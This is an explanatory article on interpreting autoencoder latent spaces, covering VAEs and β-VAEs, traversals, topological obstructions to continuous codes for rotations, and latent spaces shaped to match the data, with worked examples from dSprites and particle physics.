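# Interpreting autoencoder latent spaces: discontinuity and disentanglement

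## Autoencoders and the idea of reading their codes

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the data from that list. The list is called the code, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. An image of several thousand pixels may shrink to a code of ten numbers or fewer, which seems short enough for a person to read. One number might give the size of the object in the picture, and another its position.

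Ordinary training does not ensure that an autoencoder's codes are easy to interpret. Two nearly identical images can have codes that are far apart, and whole regions of the latent space can correspond to no image. A single number in the code can also affect several properties, so that increasing it makes, for example, an object both larger and further to the right. Researchers call such a code entangled, and they call a code disentangled if each property has its own number or block of numbers.

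Readable codes can help researchers make discoveries. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, point to science and medicine, where much of the data has no labels. A network might reduce such data to a few meaningful axes, but researchers learn something only if they understand the axes. Readable codes are also useful for editing. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, describes a code for faces in which flipping one binary number adds or removes glasses. Finally, readable codes help with oversight, because someone who can read a system's internal numbers can check which concepts the system uses. Ross and colleagues list safety auditing among the eventual uses of interpretability, though they caution that doing well at such a task is not the same as understanding the model.

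### Encoder, decoder and bottleneck

An autoencoder has two parts. In the notation of Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, the encoder f turns an input x of d numbers into a code f(x) of k numbers, with k much smaller than d. The decoder g turns the code back into d numbers. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared difference between each input and its rebuilt version:

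(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

The narrow middle of the network is called the bottleneck. Without it, the network could pass its input through unchanged, as *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes, and the code would summarise nothing. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution uses the same flat subspace as principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for summarising data with a few directions. Nonlinear networks can also follow curved structure, but their training may stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

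### The data manifold and the dSprites images

Compression on this scale works only because real data occupy very little of the input space. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, illustrate this with a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly chooses every pixel at random and, in practice, never produces a natural image. Researchers usually assume that the data lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth, curved, low-dimensional surface inside the input space. Its dimension is roughly the number of factors of variation, the properties in which the data differ. Studies of common image datasets estimate that this dimension is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixels, although it may vary from one part of the data to another.

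For photographs nobody has a list of the factors, so researchers often test autoencoders on synthetic images. The standard example is *dSprites*, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) generated by computer. Each image shows one white shape on a black background of 64 × 64 pixels, and five things vary:

- the shape (square, ellipse or heart)
- its size (6 values)
- its rotation (40 values)
- its horizontal position (32 values)
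- its vertical position (32 values)

Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. Each image has 4,096 pixels, yet five numbers identify it completely.

Unlike the other factors, shape has no natural in-between values. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) proposed the general assumption that different categories lie on separate manifolds. Under this assumption, the dSprites images form three separate four-dimensional manifolds, one for each shape.

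dSprites also shows how little perfect reconstruction guarantees. The dataset's file stores the images in a fixed order in which vertical position changes fastest, then horizontal position, then rotation, size and shape. Suppose an encoder gives each image its place in the file as a one-number code. A powerful enough decoder could rebuild every image exactly. Adding 1 to the code moves the shape one step vertically, except that after every 32 images the shape jumps back across the canvas and shifts one step sideways. Changing a square into an ellipse, with everything else equal, changes the code by 245,760. And no training image determines what the decoder should draw for a code of 1,000.5.

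*Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) warns of this kind of memorisation, and Lu uses a similar one-number code as a deliberately extreme case. Networks in practice are less extreme, but their reconstruction loss also has no term for how the codes are arranged. As Bandeira and colleagues point out, nearby inputs therefore need not receive nearby codes, and the codes can form clusters with empty space between them.

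### Variational autoencoders

The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds pressure on the arrangement of the codes. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced it, remarking that good reconstruction was already known to be insufficient for useful codes. Their encoder does not output a single code. For each coordinate (each number in the code) it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the network then draws the code at random:

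z = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The decoder has to rebuild the input from this noisy code. Training maximises an objective with two parts:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part measures reconstruction: it is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the input x, given codes z from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). For a decoder with Gaussian output of fixed spread, this is the squared error again, with a minus sign and a scaling factor, plus a constant. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. It compares the encoder's distribution with the prior p(z), a fixed distribution over codes and usually a standard Gaussian. In that case Kingma and Welling give it in closed form, summed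 over the coordinates:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing to the KL penalty and carries no information. If the encoder places an input at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, that coordinate adds about 3.8 nats to the penalty (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

The objective comes from a probability model that generates data by drawing a code from the prior and then an input from the decoder. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under this model, but that requires averaging over all possible codes, which is infeasible with a neural decoder. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2024), in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, show that log p(x) equals the two-part objective plus a second KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes given x. A KL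 divergence is never negative, so the objective is a lower bound on log p(x).

The noise matters for readability because it makes the reconstruction error depend on which codes lie near each other. Without it, a strong network can behave like a lookup table in which neighbouring codes are unrelated, as *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) explains. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains that when the noise is large, each image occupies a small cloud of codes and the clouds overlap. The decoder then sometimes receives a code that could have come from either of two images, and reconstructs the wrong one. The error is smaller if the two images are similar, so the average error is lowest when similar images have neighbouring codes.

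The KL term keeps the noise from vanishing. Without it, the encoder could shrink σ towards zero, scatter the means widely and act as a lookup table again.

### The weight β

A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a number β, so β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Larger values make the distributions the encoder assigns to different inputs overlap more. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as the main effect of β. Burgess and colleagues report that well-chosen values, usually above 1, give more disentangled codes, often with worse reconstructions.

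Detail is lost because the KL term, averaged over the data, is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the input, and a larger β penalizes that term more heavily. To see which information a network encodes first, Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true dSprites factors, let it learn how precisely to transmit each one, and slowly raised the total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the reconstructed images showed only the shape's position. They also showed its size by 7.3 nats, its identity by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because misplacing the shape by a few pixels ruins the match between the original and reconstructed images. A code with little capacity therefore keeps the properties that most affect pixel error, and a property that a person cares about may well be among the last to be encoded.

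### Traversals

The usual way to inspect a coordinate is a traversal. Burgess and colleagues encode one image, change a single coordinate in steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode each step to get a row of pictures. This range covers almost all of the probability of the prior, a standard Gaussian. For dSprites, a reader hopes to see a heart slide steadily from left to right without growing or turning, with a proper heart in every frame.

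Burgess and colleagues came close to this on a coloured version of dSprites, using a β-VAE whose code could carry more information as training went on. Of its ten coordinates, five controlled vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three controlled colour, and two did nothing. On images of chairs the rows were also smooth, but some changed a few features of the chair together, and the researchers could not say which factors the coordinates ought to match.

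A plain VAE did worse on an even simpler task. The images showed a blurred white spot on a black background, and only the spot's horizontal and vertical position varied. With β = 1, the network spread those two factors over four latent coordinates. In its traversals, the spot moved smoothly for a while and then jumped, and some images near the jumps contained two spots. With β = 150, the network used two latent coordinates and the jumps disappeared.

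This is in tension with a later, more favourable result. *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants* (2024) finds that the codes of a VAE form a smooth space, while those of convolutional autoencoders and denoising autoencoders (which learn to rebuild clean images from corrupted ones) do not. But it examined the geometry of the codes and how they respond to noise in the images, not traversals. A latent space can look smooth in that sense and still contain jumps along a particular coordinate.

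Traversals are limited because each one follows a single line through the latent space, starting from one image. A coordinate that moves a large heart sideways might change a small square in some other way. Ross and colleagues use sliders that let a person vary all the coordinates together, which reveals more of these interactions between coordinates.

### What it takes to read a coordinate

Three requirements have to hold before a person can treat a coordinate as a concept.

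A small change to an image should barely move its code, and a small change to a code should barely alter the decoded image. A break is a place where nearly identical inputs receive codes that are far apart.

Any code that a reader may choose must decode to something sensible. This can fail in gaps, which are regions of the latent space to which the encoder sends no data, because training barely constrains the decoder's output there.

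Each coordinate must track one property that a person can name. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions and scores for this requirement, but these do not all agree.

These requirements are independent, as three small codes for dSprites images show.

A code can have a discontinuity as its only flaw. Suppose horizontal position runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the coordinate equals that position plus ½, minus 1 whenever the sum reaches 1. The coordinate depends only on horizontal position, and every value from 0 up to 1 decodes to a proper image. But a heart just left of the centre gets a code near 1, while a heart just right of it gets a code near 0. In a traversal, the heart moves from the middle to the right edge, reappears at the left edge and returns to the middle.

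Suppose a coordinate is 0 for squares, 1 for ellipses and 2 for hearts. It tracks one nameable property, the kind of shape, and doesn't change when a shape is moved, rotated or resized. But there are no data at 0.5, and the decoder may draw a smear there. Whether an in-between image counts as sensible is partly the reader's choice. Lu, for example, would accept a trapezoid halfway between a square and a triangle, even if the data contain no trapezoids.

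The last code starts from size s and horizontal position h, rescaled so that they are independent standard Gaussians. Its coordinates are (s + h)/√2 and (s − h)/√2, which rotate the plane by 45 degrees and flip one axis. Small changes in the code still correspond to small changes in the image, and every pair of values still decodes to a proper image. But raising the first coordinate makes the heart both grow and move right.

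This last failure is the hardest to remove by training. Mathieu and colleagues show that with the usual Gaussian prior, the β-VAE objective does not change when the code rotates, so a smooth code without gaps can mix its factors and score as well as one that separates them. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that factors needing different precision tend to separate because the encoder sets the noise for each coordinate separately, so these factors fit best on different coordinates. This would not separate two factors that need the same precision.

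### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an overcomplete code, with more numbers than the input, rather than a narrow bottleneck. Training keeps most of these numbers, called latents, at zero for any one input. This design assumes that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any given observation, as Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2012. Researchers now apply SAEs to the activations of another network, such as a language model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. Researchers hope that each latent will switch on for one concept that the network uses.

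## Data that cannot be encoded without a break

One of the codes in the previous section jumped whenever a heart crossed the centre of the canvas. Measuring the heart's position from the left edge removes that break, but for some data no such repair exists. The simplest example is an object that turns through a full circle, like the hearts in dSprites. After 360 degrees the image is the same as at the start, but a single number can return to its starting value only by going back through earlier values or by jumping.

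### Why one number cannot hold a full turn

Suppose an encoder gives each image of a turning heart one number, f(θ), where θ is the heart's angle. Suppose also that f is continuous, so that a slight turn changes the code only slightly. Now compare each heart with the heart that points the opposite way:

h(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°)

Rotating both hearts by half a turn swaps them, so h(θ + 180°) = −h(θ). If h is positive at one angle, it is negative half a turn later. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that goes from positive to negative passes through zero. So h(θ) = 0 at some angle, where two hearts pointing in opposite directions have the same code.

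The decoder produces one image for each code, so it gets at least one of these two hearts wrong. If the two images are a distance d apart, the two errors add up to at least d, and one of them is at least d/2. More layers or longer training cannot help, because any encoder without a break gives two very different inputs the same code.

*Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) applies the higher-dimensional version of this argument, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, to codes with fewer numbers than the data manifold has dimensions. Every patch of such a manifold, however small, contains inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The circle has one dimension and its code has one number, so the bad reconstructions can be confined to one part of the circle.

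### The seam at 0 degrees

The obvious one-number code is the angle itself, from 0 up to 360. Hearts at 1° and 3° get codes that differ by 2. Hearts at 359° and 1° are also 2° apart, but their codes differ by 358. The average of those two codes is 180, which decodes to an upside-down heart.

A traversal does not reveal the break, because the break is in the encoder and a traversal tests only the decoder. If we decode 0, 30, 60 and so on up to 330, the heart turns steadily through almost a full circle, and every frame shows a proper heart. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) points out that when a decoder repeats every 360 degrees, every code gives a valid pose, and the discontinuity lies among the orientations, not in the latent space. To see it, a reader has to encode a film of the heart turning past 0° and watch the coordinate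 climb to 359 and then drop.

Because a network built from continuous functions cannot jump, the code runs back through all its values within a narrow range of angles. If that range is the two degrees between 359° and 1°, the upright heart at 0° gets a code near 180, and the decoder draws it upside down.

Rotating a symmetric shape still traces a loop, but a shorter one. A square looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees and an ellipse after 180, so an encoder can recover their angles only within those ranges, and the break moves to the end of the range. The same problem occurs in software that detects tilted objects in images. *Fourier Series Coder* (2026) describes angles that run from −90° up to 90°, where two rectangles on either side of the boundary can almost coincide while their angles differ by nearly 180 degrees.

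### The ring and its price

Encoding each heart with two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), removes the seam by placing the hearts on a ring of radius 1. The heart at 359° has the code (0.9998, −0.0175) and the heart at 1° has (0.9998, 0.0175). They are 0.035 apart, the same distance as between the hearts at 1° and 3°. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses this pair of numbers as its first example of a continuous code.

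But the first coordinate is 0.5 at both 60° and 300°, so a reader needs both coordinates and a formula, the two-argument arctangent, to recover the angle. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to a three-number variant built from shifted cosines. Rotation can still have its own block of coordinates, which counts as disentangled under the looser definition, but no single coordinate gives the angle.

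The ring causes more problems for traversals. A traversal that starts at the upright heart, with the code (1, 0), and lowers the first coordinate while the second stays at 0 passes through (0.5, 0) and (0, 0) before reaching the upside-down heart at (−1, 0). The ring avoids a break in the encoding, but every point between these two hearts lies inside it, where there are no data. The centre is equally close to all angles, and training gives the decoder no reason to draw one heart there rather than another. *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* (Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues, 2018) describes the general problem, which is that moving along the extra directions either leaves the output unchanged or takes it off the data manifold.

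In a VAE the ring also conflicts with the prior. If the means lie on a ring of radius r around the origin, then μ₁² + μ₂² = r² for every image, so the means add r²/2 nats to each image's KL penalty. A ring of radius 2 adds 2 nats. A smaller ring adds less but crowds the angles together. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary VAE may well learn such a ring, and that raising β eventually collapses it. The paper's remedy is a latent space that is itself circular.

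### Homeomorphisms

The circle and the line differ in topology, meaning the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. A homeomorphism is a continuous map that pairs every point of one shape with exactly one point of another and whose inverse is also continuous. A circle is homeomorphic to the outline of a square but not to a line segment, because removing one interior point cuts a segment in two, while a circle with one point removed is still in one piece.

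If a continuous encoder and decoder reconstruct all the data perfectly, then the encoder is a homeomorphism between the data manifold and the set of codes it produces. Kvalheim and Sontag also prove the converse, so perfect autoencoding is possible exactly when a copy of the data manifold fits into the latent space. The number of factors therefore does not determine how many coordinates a continuous code needs.

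| What varies in the data | Dimension | Coordinates needed |
|---|---|---|
| An object's angle about one axis | 1 | 2 |
| A direction in space (a sphere) | 2 | 3 |
| Two joints that each turn fully (a torus) | 2 | 3 |
| An object's orientation in space | 3 | 5 |

The last row comes from standard results that Zhou and colleagues apply to neural networks. These results show that an object that can turn freely has no continuous code in three or four numbers.

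### The theorem of de Haan and Falorsi

Even if the latent space is a circle, and so matches the data, the encoder still has a break, although the break can lie away from the data. De Haan and Falorsi (2018) prove this in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* for an encoder that accepts every possible input, including images that show nothing sensible, always outputs a point on the manifold, and is a homeomorphism on the data. The proof for the turning heart runs as follows.

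1. One full turn of the heart is a loop of images. Within the data manifold nobody can shrink this loop to a point, just as a rubber band around a pole cannot shrink without leaving the pole.
2. In the space of all images the loop does shrink. Fade every heart gradually towards the same plain grey, and the loop ends as a single grey image.
3. If the encoder were continuous everywhere, encoding each stage of the fading would shrink the encoded loop to a point too, and it would never leave the latent circle.
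4. But the encoder is a homeomorphism on the hearts, so the encoded loop goes once around the latent circle and cannot shrink. This is a contradiction, so the encoder has a break somewhere.

The theorem covers loops and their higher-dimensional counterparts, such as a sphere that cannot shrink to a point within the data. It does not apply to shapes without such features. For example, horizontal position creates no obstruction because it runs from one edge of the canvas to the other without wrapping around.

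The break that this result guarantees need not affect any real image. An encoder can compute two numbers and divide both by the length of the vector they form, which puts the input on the ring. The division fails only where both numbers are zero, which need not happen for any of the heart images. Such an encoder is continuous on all the data and breaks only at some faded or blended image, where no angle is better than another. Someone who encodes only clean images will not notice the break, but heavily corrupted images could land near it, and their codes could then change abruptly.

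The proof about one-number codes has more serious consequences, because such a code must either be discontinuous at some heart image or give two different hearts the same number. Neither result applies to an encoder that outputs two ordinary coordinates without the division that puts them on the ring. That encoder can be continuous on every input, since a grey image may land inside the ring. The theorem applies only when a design forces every input onto the manifold.

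De Haan and Falorsi also show that a suitable encoder always exists. A network maps the inputs into a flat space with enough coordinates (2d + 1 suffice for a manifold of dimension d), and a fixed function then moves each output to the nearest point of the manifold. That function is continuous almost everywhere but hard to compute for many manifolds, so in practice people design a formula for each case.

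### Four encoders for rotations in space

The worked example compares four designs for representing the orientation of an object that can turn about any axis. In each, a network outputs a few numbers and a fixed formula converts them into a rotation.

The first uses three numbers, which form an arrow whose direction is the axis of the rotation and whose length is the angle. The exponential map, which converts the arrow to a rotation, is continuous, and so is the network. The whole encoder is therefore continuous on every input, which the theorem rules out. The failure resembles the seam in the turning heart example. As an object turns smoothly about a fixed axis, the arrow grows, but after a full turn its length has to return to zero.

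A quaternion represents a rotation as four numbers, scaled to length 1. A rotation by θ about the vertical axis has the quaternion (cos(θ/2), 0, 0, sin(θ/2)). At 0° this is (1, 0, 0, 0), and after a full turn it is (−1, 0, 0, 0), which represents the same rotation. Every rotation has two opposite codes like these, and the encoder has to choose one. Almost identical rotations on either side of the boundary between choices therefore get codes of opposite sign. *PosePlaner* (2026), which estimates the positions and orientations of cameras or objects, avoids quaternions for this reason.

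A third design uses five numbers, three for the axis and two for the angle, which is encoded as a point on a ring. Five numbers are enough in principle, but this design still has a break. A half turn about an axis pointing up is the same rotation as a half turn about an axis pointing down, so the encoder must again choose between opposite axes, and somewhere it gives opposite axes to two neighbouring half turns.

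Only the fourth, which uses six numbers to form two arrows, encodes rotations without a break. The formula scales the first arrow to length 1, makes the second perpendicular to the first and also of length 1, and computes a third perpendicular to both. The three arrows are the columns of a rotation matrix. Encoding a rotation only requires copying the first two columns of its matrix, with no choice between equivalent codes. These columns change smoothly with the rotation, and they never have zero length or point along the same line.

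Falorsi and colleagues had already tested all four. They used a fixed nonlinear rule to turn each rotation into a list of 64 numbers, trained autoencoders on the lists, and followed 1,000 continuous paths through the data. For each step along a path, they divided the change in the encoder's output by the change in its input. They counted the path as broken if the largest of these ratios was more than ten times their 90th percentile.

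| Design | Numbers | Reconstruction error | Paths with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis arrow with length as angle | 3 | 4.02 | 100% |
| Quaternion | 4 | 0.29 | 99.2% |
| Axis plus ring | 5 | 0.29 | 100% |
| Two arrows | 6 | 0.01 | 0% |

The quaternion and axis-plus-ring designs have fairly small average errors, so someone who looked only at reconstruction might accept them, even though nearly every path through their codes breaks.

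The result is less clear for images. The same researchers rendered a million images of a cube with coloured faces and compared how much probability each VAE gave to them, measured as negative log-likelihood (lower is better). With an ordinary decoder, the two-arrow design scored 123.6, worse than quaternions at 111.8 and axis plus ring at 106.0. It did clearly better than the others, scoring 46.9, only when the decoder applied the encoded rotation to a learned description of the object. Even then it needed two extra training terms, one of which used pairs of images from neighbouring rotations, and without those terms it scored about 235. Topology therefore determines which encoders can be continuous, but training may still fail to find the continuous solution. Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, saw this even for rotation in a plane,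 where two of three illustrated runs with a circular latent space ended with breaks.

Zhou and colleagues, who arrived at the same six-number code for rotations, compared continuous and discontinuous codes in an autoencoder test. The discontinuous codes gave average errors up to 6 to 14 times higher. At certain angles, their error stayed above 170 degrees even after training had converged, close to the maximum possible error of 180 degrees.

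### False anomalies in particle physics

In physics, the same obstruction can be mistaken for a discovery. Physicists sometimes train an autoencoder on ordinary particle collisions and treat any event it rebuilds badly as a possible sign of something new. Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) tested this method on data whose topology they knew in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*.

The first experiment used 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle and a one-number code. After 20,000 passes through the data, the network rebuilt most of the circle well but failed around one angle, where the loss was about 1,000 times the typical value. The angle was arbitrary and depended on random initialisation and training. A sphere with a two-number code failed in the same way, with a puncture at one arbitrary spot.

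The next dataset contained simulated collisions that each produce three particles. An energy and three components of momentum for each particle give twelve numbers per event. Physical laws impose seven constraints on these numbers, so the events lie on a five-dimensional manifold. Conservation of momentum leaves six free numbers, and fixing the total energy restricts them to the surface of a rounded six-dimensional body. This surface has the topology of a five-dimensional sphere, so a continuous encoder cannot give every event a distinct code of five numbers.

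Batson and colleagues simulated a search for a heavy particle that decays into two of the three observed particles. In these events, the pair always has the same invariant mass, which is calculated from the two particles' energies and momenta. The researchers removed events in a band around that value from the training data, trained an autoencoder with five latent coordinates on the rest, and checked whether it reconstructed the removed events poorly.

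The network filled in the missing band smoothly, and the losses for the new-particle events and the ordinary events had almost the same distribution. A loss threshold of 0.01 flagged 0.074% of the new-particle events and about 0.033% of the ordinary ones. The worst losses belonged to a few ordinary events near the edge of the removed band, where the break in the network's encoding fell. When the researchers trained on all the data, the worst events clustered at a generic place, and the ordinary events had a longer tail of large losses than the new-particle ones.

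Only one of the two failures is topological. The large losses disappeared when the latent space had more than five coordinates, as they should once the sphere fits into it, so the break explains the false anomalies. But the network still missed the real anomalies. It rebuilt them because neural networks interpolate well, even on shapes without a topological obstruction. When Batson and colleagues cut the bottom out of a simple bowl-shaped surface, the network filled in the missing part with smaller errors than at the rim.

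Extra coordinates do not reliably solve the problem either. For rotation matrices, the loss with five coordinates was about as high as with three, although five are enough in theory. For a torus in four-dimensional space, training with three coordinates occasionally produced the doughnut shape that solves the problem, but more often pinched one of the torus's circles in two places.

### Does a finite dataset escape?

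All these proofs concern complete, continuous manifolds. A real dataset is a finite list of points, and an encoder could put its break between two of them or in a region where data are scarce. The problem may therefore be only theoretical.

The reply is largely right about reconstruction. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023) prove this in *Why should autoencoders work?* for codes with at least as many numbers as the manifold has dimensions. For any finite training set, some autoencoder accurately reconstructs every point outside an arbitrarily small region that contains no training points. The average error can therefore be as close to zero as one likes, but the worst error cannot. For a circle of radius 1, the worst error is always at least 1, which agrees with the bound of d/2 above because opposite points are a distance 2 apart.

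The steeper the network, the smaller the bad region can be. Suppose that moving an input a small distance moves its reconstruction at most 99 times as far. Then the error changes by at most 100 times the distance moved, so it stays above ½ for at least 0.005 on either side of the worst point. On the circle, this is a little over half a degree in total. The rotations in dSprites are about nine degrees apart, so a region of that size could sit between two of them unnoticed.

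Trained networks do not always manage this. Batson and colleagues found that a network could memorise 12 points on a circle, but it then reconstructed the rest of the circle poorly. With 20 points and 100,000 passes through the data, it still reconstructed at least one training point badly. A steeper activation function let it fit the break between those 20 points, but not once there were about 100 or more. When the researchers thinned out the data on one side of the circle, the break moved there, as the reply predicts. That lowers the average error by making the rarest inputs the most likely to be reconstructed badly.

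The reply is much less helpful to someone interpreting the codes. Suppose the break falls between the training images at 355° and 4°, and the decoder rebuilds both perfectly. Their codes still lie at opposite ends of the coordinate. Anyone who judges similarity by distance between codes will conclude that these two hearts are the most different pair in the dataset, and a path between them through the latent space rotates the heart by 351° instead of 9°. Kvalheim and Sontag's theorem guarantees that a path through well-rebuilt images exists, but not that it is short.

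The location of the break can also vary between training runs. In Kvalheim and Sontag's experiment, a network compressed two interlaced circles into one number. Training determined where the network cut each circle, and repeated runs gave different results. Two researchers who train the same model on the same rotating object may therefore get coordinates that start at different, arbitrary angles.

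The obstruction disappears when the object cannot physically reach part of the loop, but not when that part is merely missing from the sample. A door that swings through 90 degrees, or a robot joint with a stop, traces an arc, and one number can describe an arc continuously. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work on robot arms that kept the joints within a limited range and reached very low errors with an encoding that would be discontinuous over a full turn.

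## Latent spaces built to match the shape of the data

The breaks described in the previous section arise because a flat latent space has to hold a loop or a sphere. Researchers can instead give the latent space the same shape as the data. If a rotating heart's angle is encoded as a point on a circle, the codes for 359° and 1° are neighbours, and a traversal has no empty middle to cross.

### Spheres, rotations and arbitrary surfaces

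Davidson and colleagues built a spherical latent space in 2018 with the hyperspherical VAE. Its encoder outputs a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is centred on one point of a sphere, and its prior is uniform over the sphere. In the same year, Falorsi and colleagues applied the idea to Lie groups, which are smooth families of transformations, with their rotation VAEs.

*Diffusion Variational Autoencoders* (Pérez Rey, Menkovski and Portegies, 2019) presents a more general method. The encoder outputs a point on a chosen surface and a length of time. To add noise, the method moves the point in several small random steps through the surrounding space, returning it to the nearest point on the surface after each step. These steps approximate Brownian motion, which plays the role of Gaussian noise on a curved surface. A longer time makes the code less precise.

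They tested the method on a simple periodic picture that shifts horizontally and vertically and wraps around at the edges, so the data form a torus. With a sphere as the latent space, the mean squared error was 0.028 and large parts of the sphere stayed empty. With a torus, the error was 0.009. An ordinary flat latent space with two coordinates did just as well, at 0.0085, although a plane cannot represent a torus without a break, so here again the break can't be detected from the average error.

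Even with a torus, the right shape for the data, the model did not recover the shifts when fine detail dominated the picture. Pérez Rey and colleagues expect convolutional networks, which use the positions of the pixels, to do better.

### Building the latent space one factor at a time

Van Hulst and colleagues give the most systematic version, a framework that assembles a latent space from simple parts. Each factor of variation gets a part with a matching shape, and an encoder distribution and a prior defined on that part.

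| Part | Suitable factor | Encoder distribution | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | unbounded quantity | Gaussian | standard Gaussian |
| Half-line | quantity that cannot be negative | exponential | exponential |
| Interval | quantity with two limits | Kumaraswamy | uniform |
| Circle | angle | wrapped normal | uniform |
| Sphere | direction in space | von Mises–Fisher | uniform |

The Kumaraswamy distribution is a distribution between 0 and 1 with a flexible shape, and the wrapped normal is a Gaussian wrapped around a circle. The product of two circles is a torus, and the product of a circle and an interval is a cylinder.

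Training stays simple because the KL penalty splits into one term per part. Suppose that the encoder treats two parts independently, so q(z|x) = q₁(z₁|x) q₂(z₂|x), and that the prior does too, so p(z) = p₁(z₁) p₂(z₂). The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over codes drawn from q. The logarithm turns the products into a sum:

log(q/p) = log(q₁/p₁) + log(q₂/p₂)

Each term on the right depends on only one part of the code, so averaging over the other part leaves it unchanged. Therefore

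KL(q‖p) = KL(q₁‖p₁) + KL(q₂‖p₂)

The Gaussian formula from the first section, with its sum over coordinates, is a special case. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, so a designer can change one part without changing the others.

### A worked case: one angle and one bounded quantity

Suppose the images show hearts rotated through a full circle, with sizes between a minimum and a maximum. These images form a cylinder, and the VAE processes each one as follows.

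1. The encoder computes two numbers and divides them by their joint length, which gives a point on a ring and hence an angle μ. It also computes a positive spread σ for the angle and two positive numbers, a and b, for the size.
2. The network draws an angle θ = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and wraps it around the circle. It draws a size h = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The result always lies between 0 and 1.
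3. The decoder receives cos θ, sin θ and h, so its input does not jump when the angle passes 360°.

For moderate σ, the KL penalty for the angle is approximately

½ (log 2π − log σ² − 1)

With σ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the penalty is 2.7 nats. The formula does not contain μ, so the penalty is the same for every angle and depends only on how precisely the code specifies the angle.

### Why a Gaussian ring collapses as β rises

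In an ordinary VAE the penalty does depend on position: as the previous section showed, a ring of radius r adds r²/2 nats. If both coordinates have noise σ, the angle is uncertain by about σ/r, and the full penalty is

r²/2 + σ² − 1 − log σ²

For the same precision of 0.1 radians, the KL divergence for a ring is lowest at a radius of about 1.4, where it is 3.9 nats, compared with 2.7 nats on a true circle.

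The direction in which the penalty pushes the codes matters more than the size of the extra penalty. The penalty is lowest for a code at the origin, the centre of the ring, where all angles coincide. As β grows, moving the codes inwards and widening their noise reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, until every heart has the same code distribution. A large β also blurs the angles on a true circle, but the penalty is the same at every angle, so it doesn't pull the codes together. Van Hulst and colleagues note that setting β to zero would preserve the Gaussian ring but would also remove all the regularisation and lead to overfitting.

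### Shapes with two descriptions of the same point

Some data do not form a product of simple parts. One example is the set of images of a bar at angle θ, with brightness h at one end and 1 − h at the other. Turning the bar by 180° produces the same image as swapping the two brightnesses, so (h, θ) and (1 − h, θ + 180°) describe the same image. Treating each such pair as a single point turns the cylinder of all (h, θ) values into a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. A shape made by merging points in this way is called a quotient.

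The framework keeps the encoder on the cylinder but gives the decoder only features that are equal for both descriptions. To find them, a designer averages candidate functions over the two descriptions. The average of cos θ is zero, because half a turn reverses its sign. The same happens to sin θ and h − ½. Products of two such functions survive, and they lead to five features:

cos 2θ, sin 2θ, (h − ½)², (h − ½) cos θ, (h − ½) sin θ

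The first two determine the angle up to half a turn, and the last two determine which value of h belongs to which angle. Van Hulst and colleagues prove that suitable features exist whenever the equivalent descriptions of each point are related by a finite symmetry group. Their construction also covers the orientations of objects in space and Klein bottles, which appear in the analysis of small patches of natural images.

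This does not remove the break from the encoder. When the bar turns by 180° with h = ½, the image returns to its starting point but the angle on the cylinder advances by half a turn, so at some point in the rotation the encoder has to switch from one description of the image to the other. Pérez Rey and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their version of projective space, which is also a quotient. A reader who wants nearby images to have nearby codes should therefore compare the five features, not the raw coordinates.

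### Anchor points

Training leaves the zero point of a circular coordinate arbitrary. If the encoder adds 40° to every angle and the decoder subtracts it again, the reconstruction and the KL penalty stay the same.

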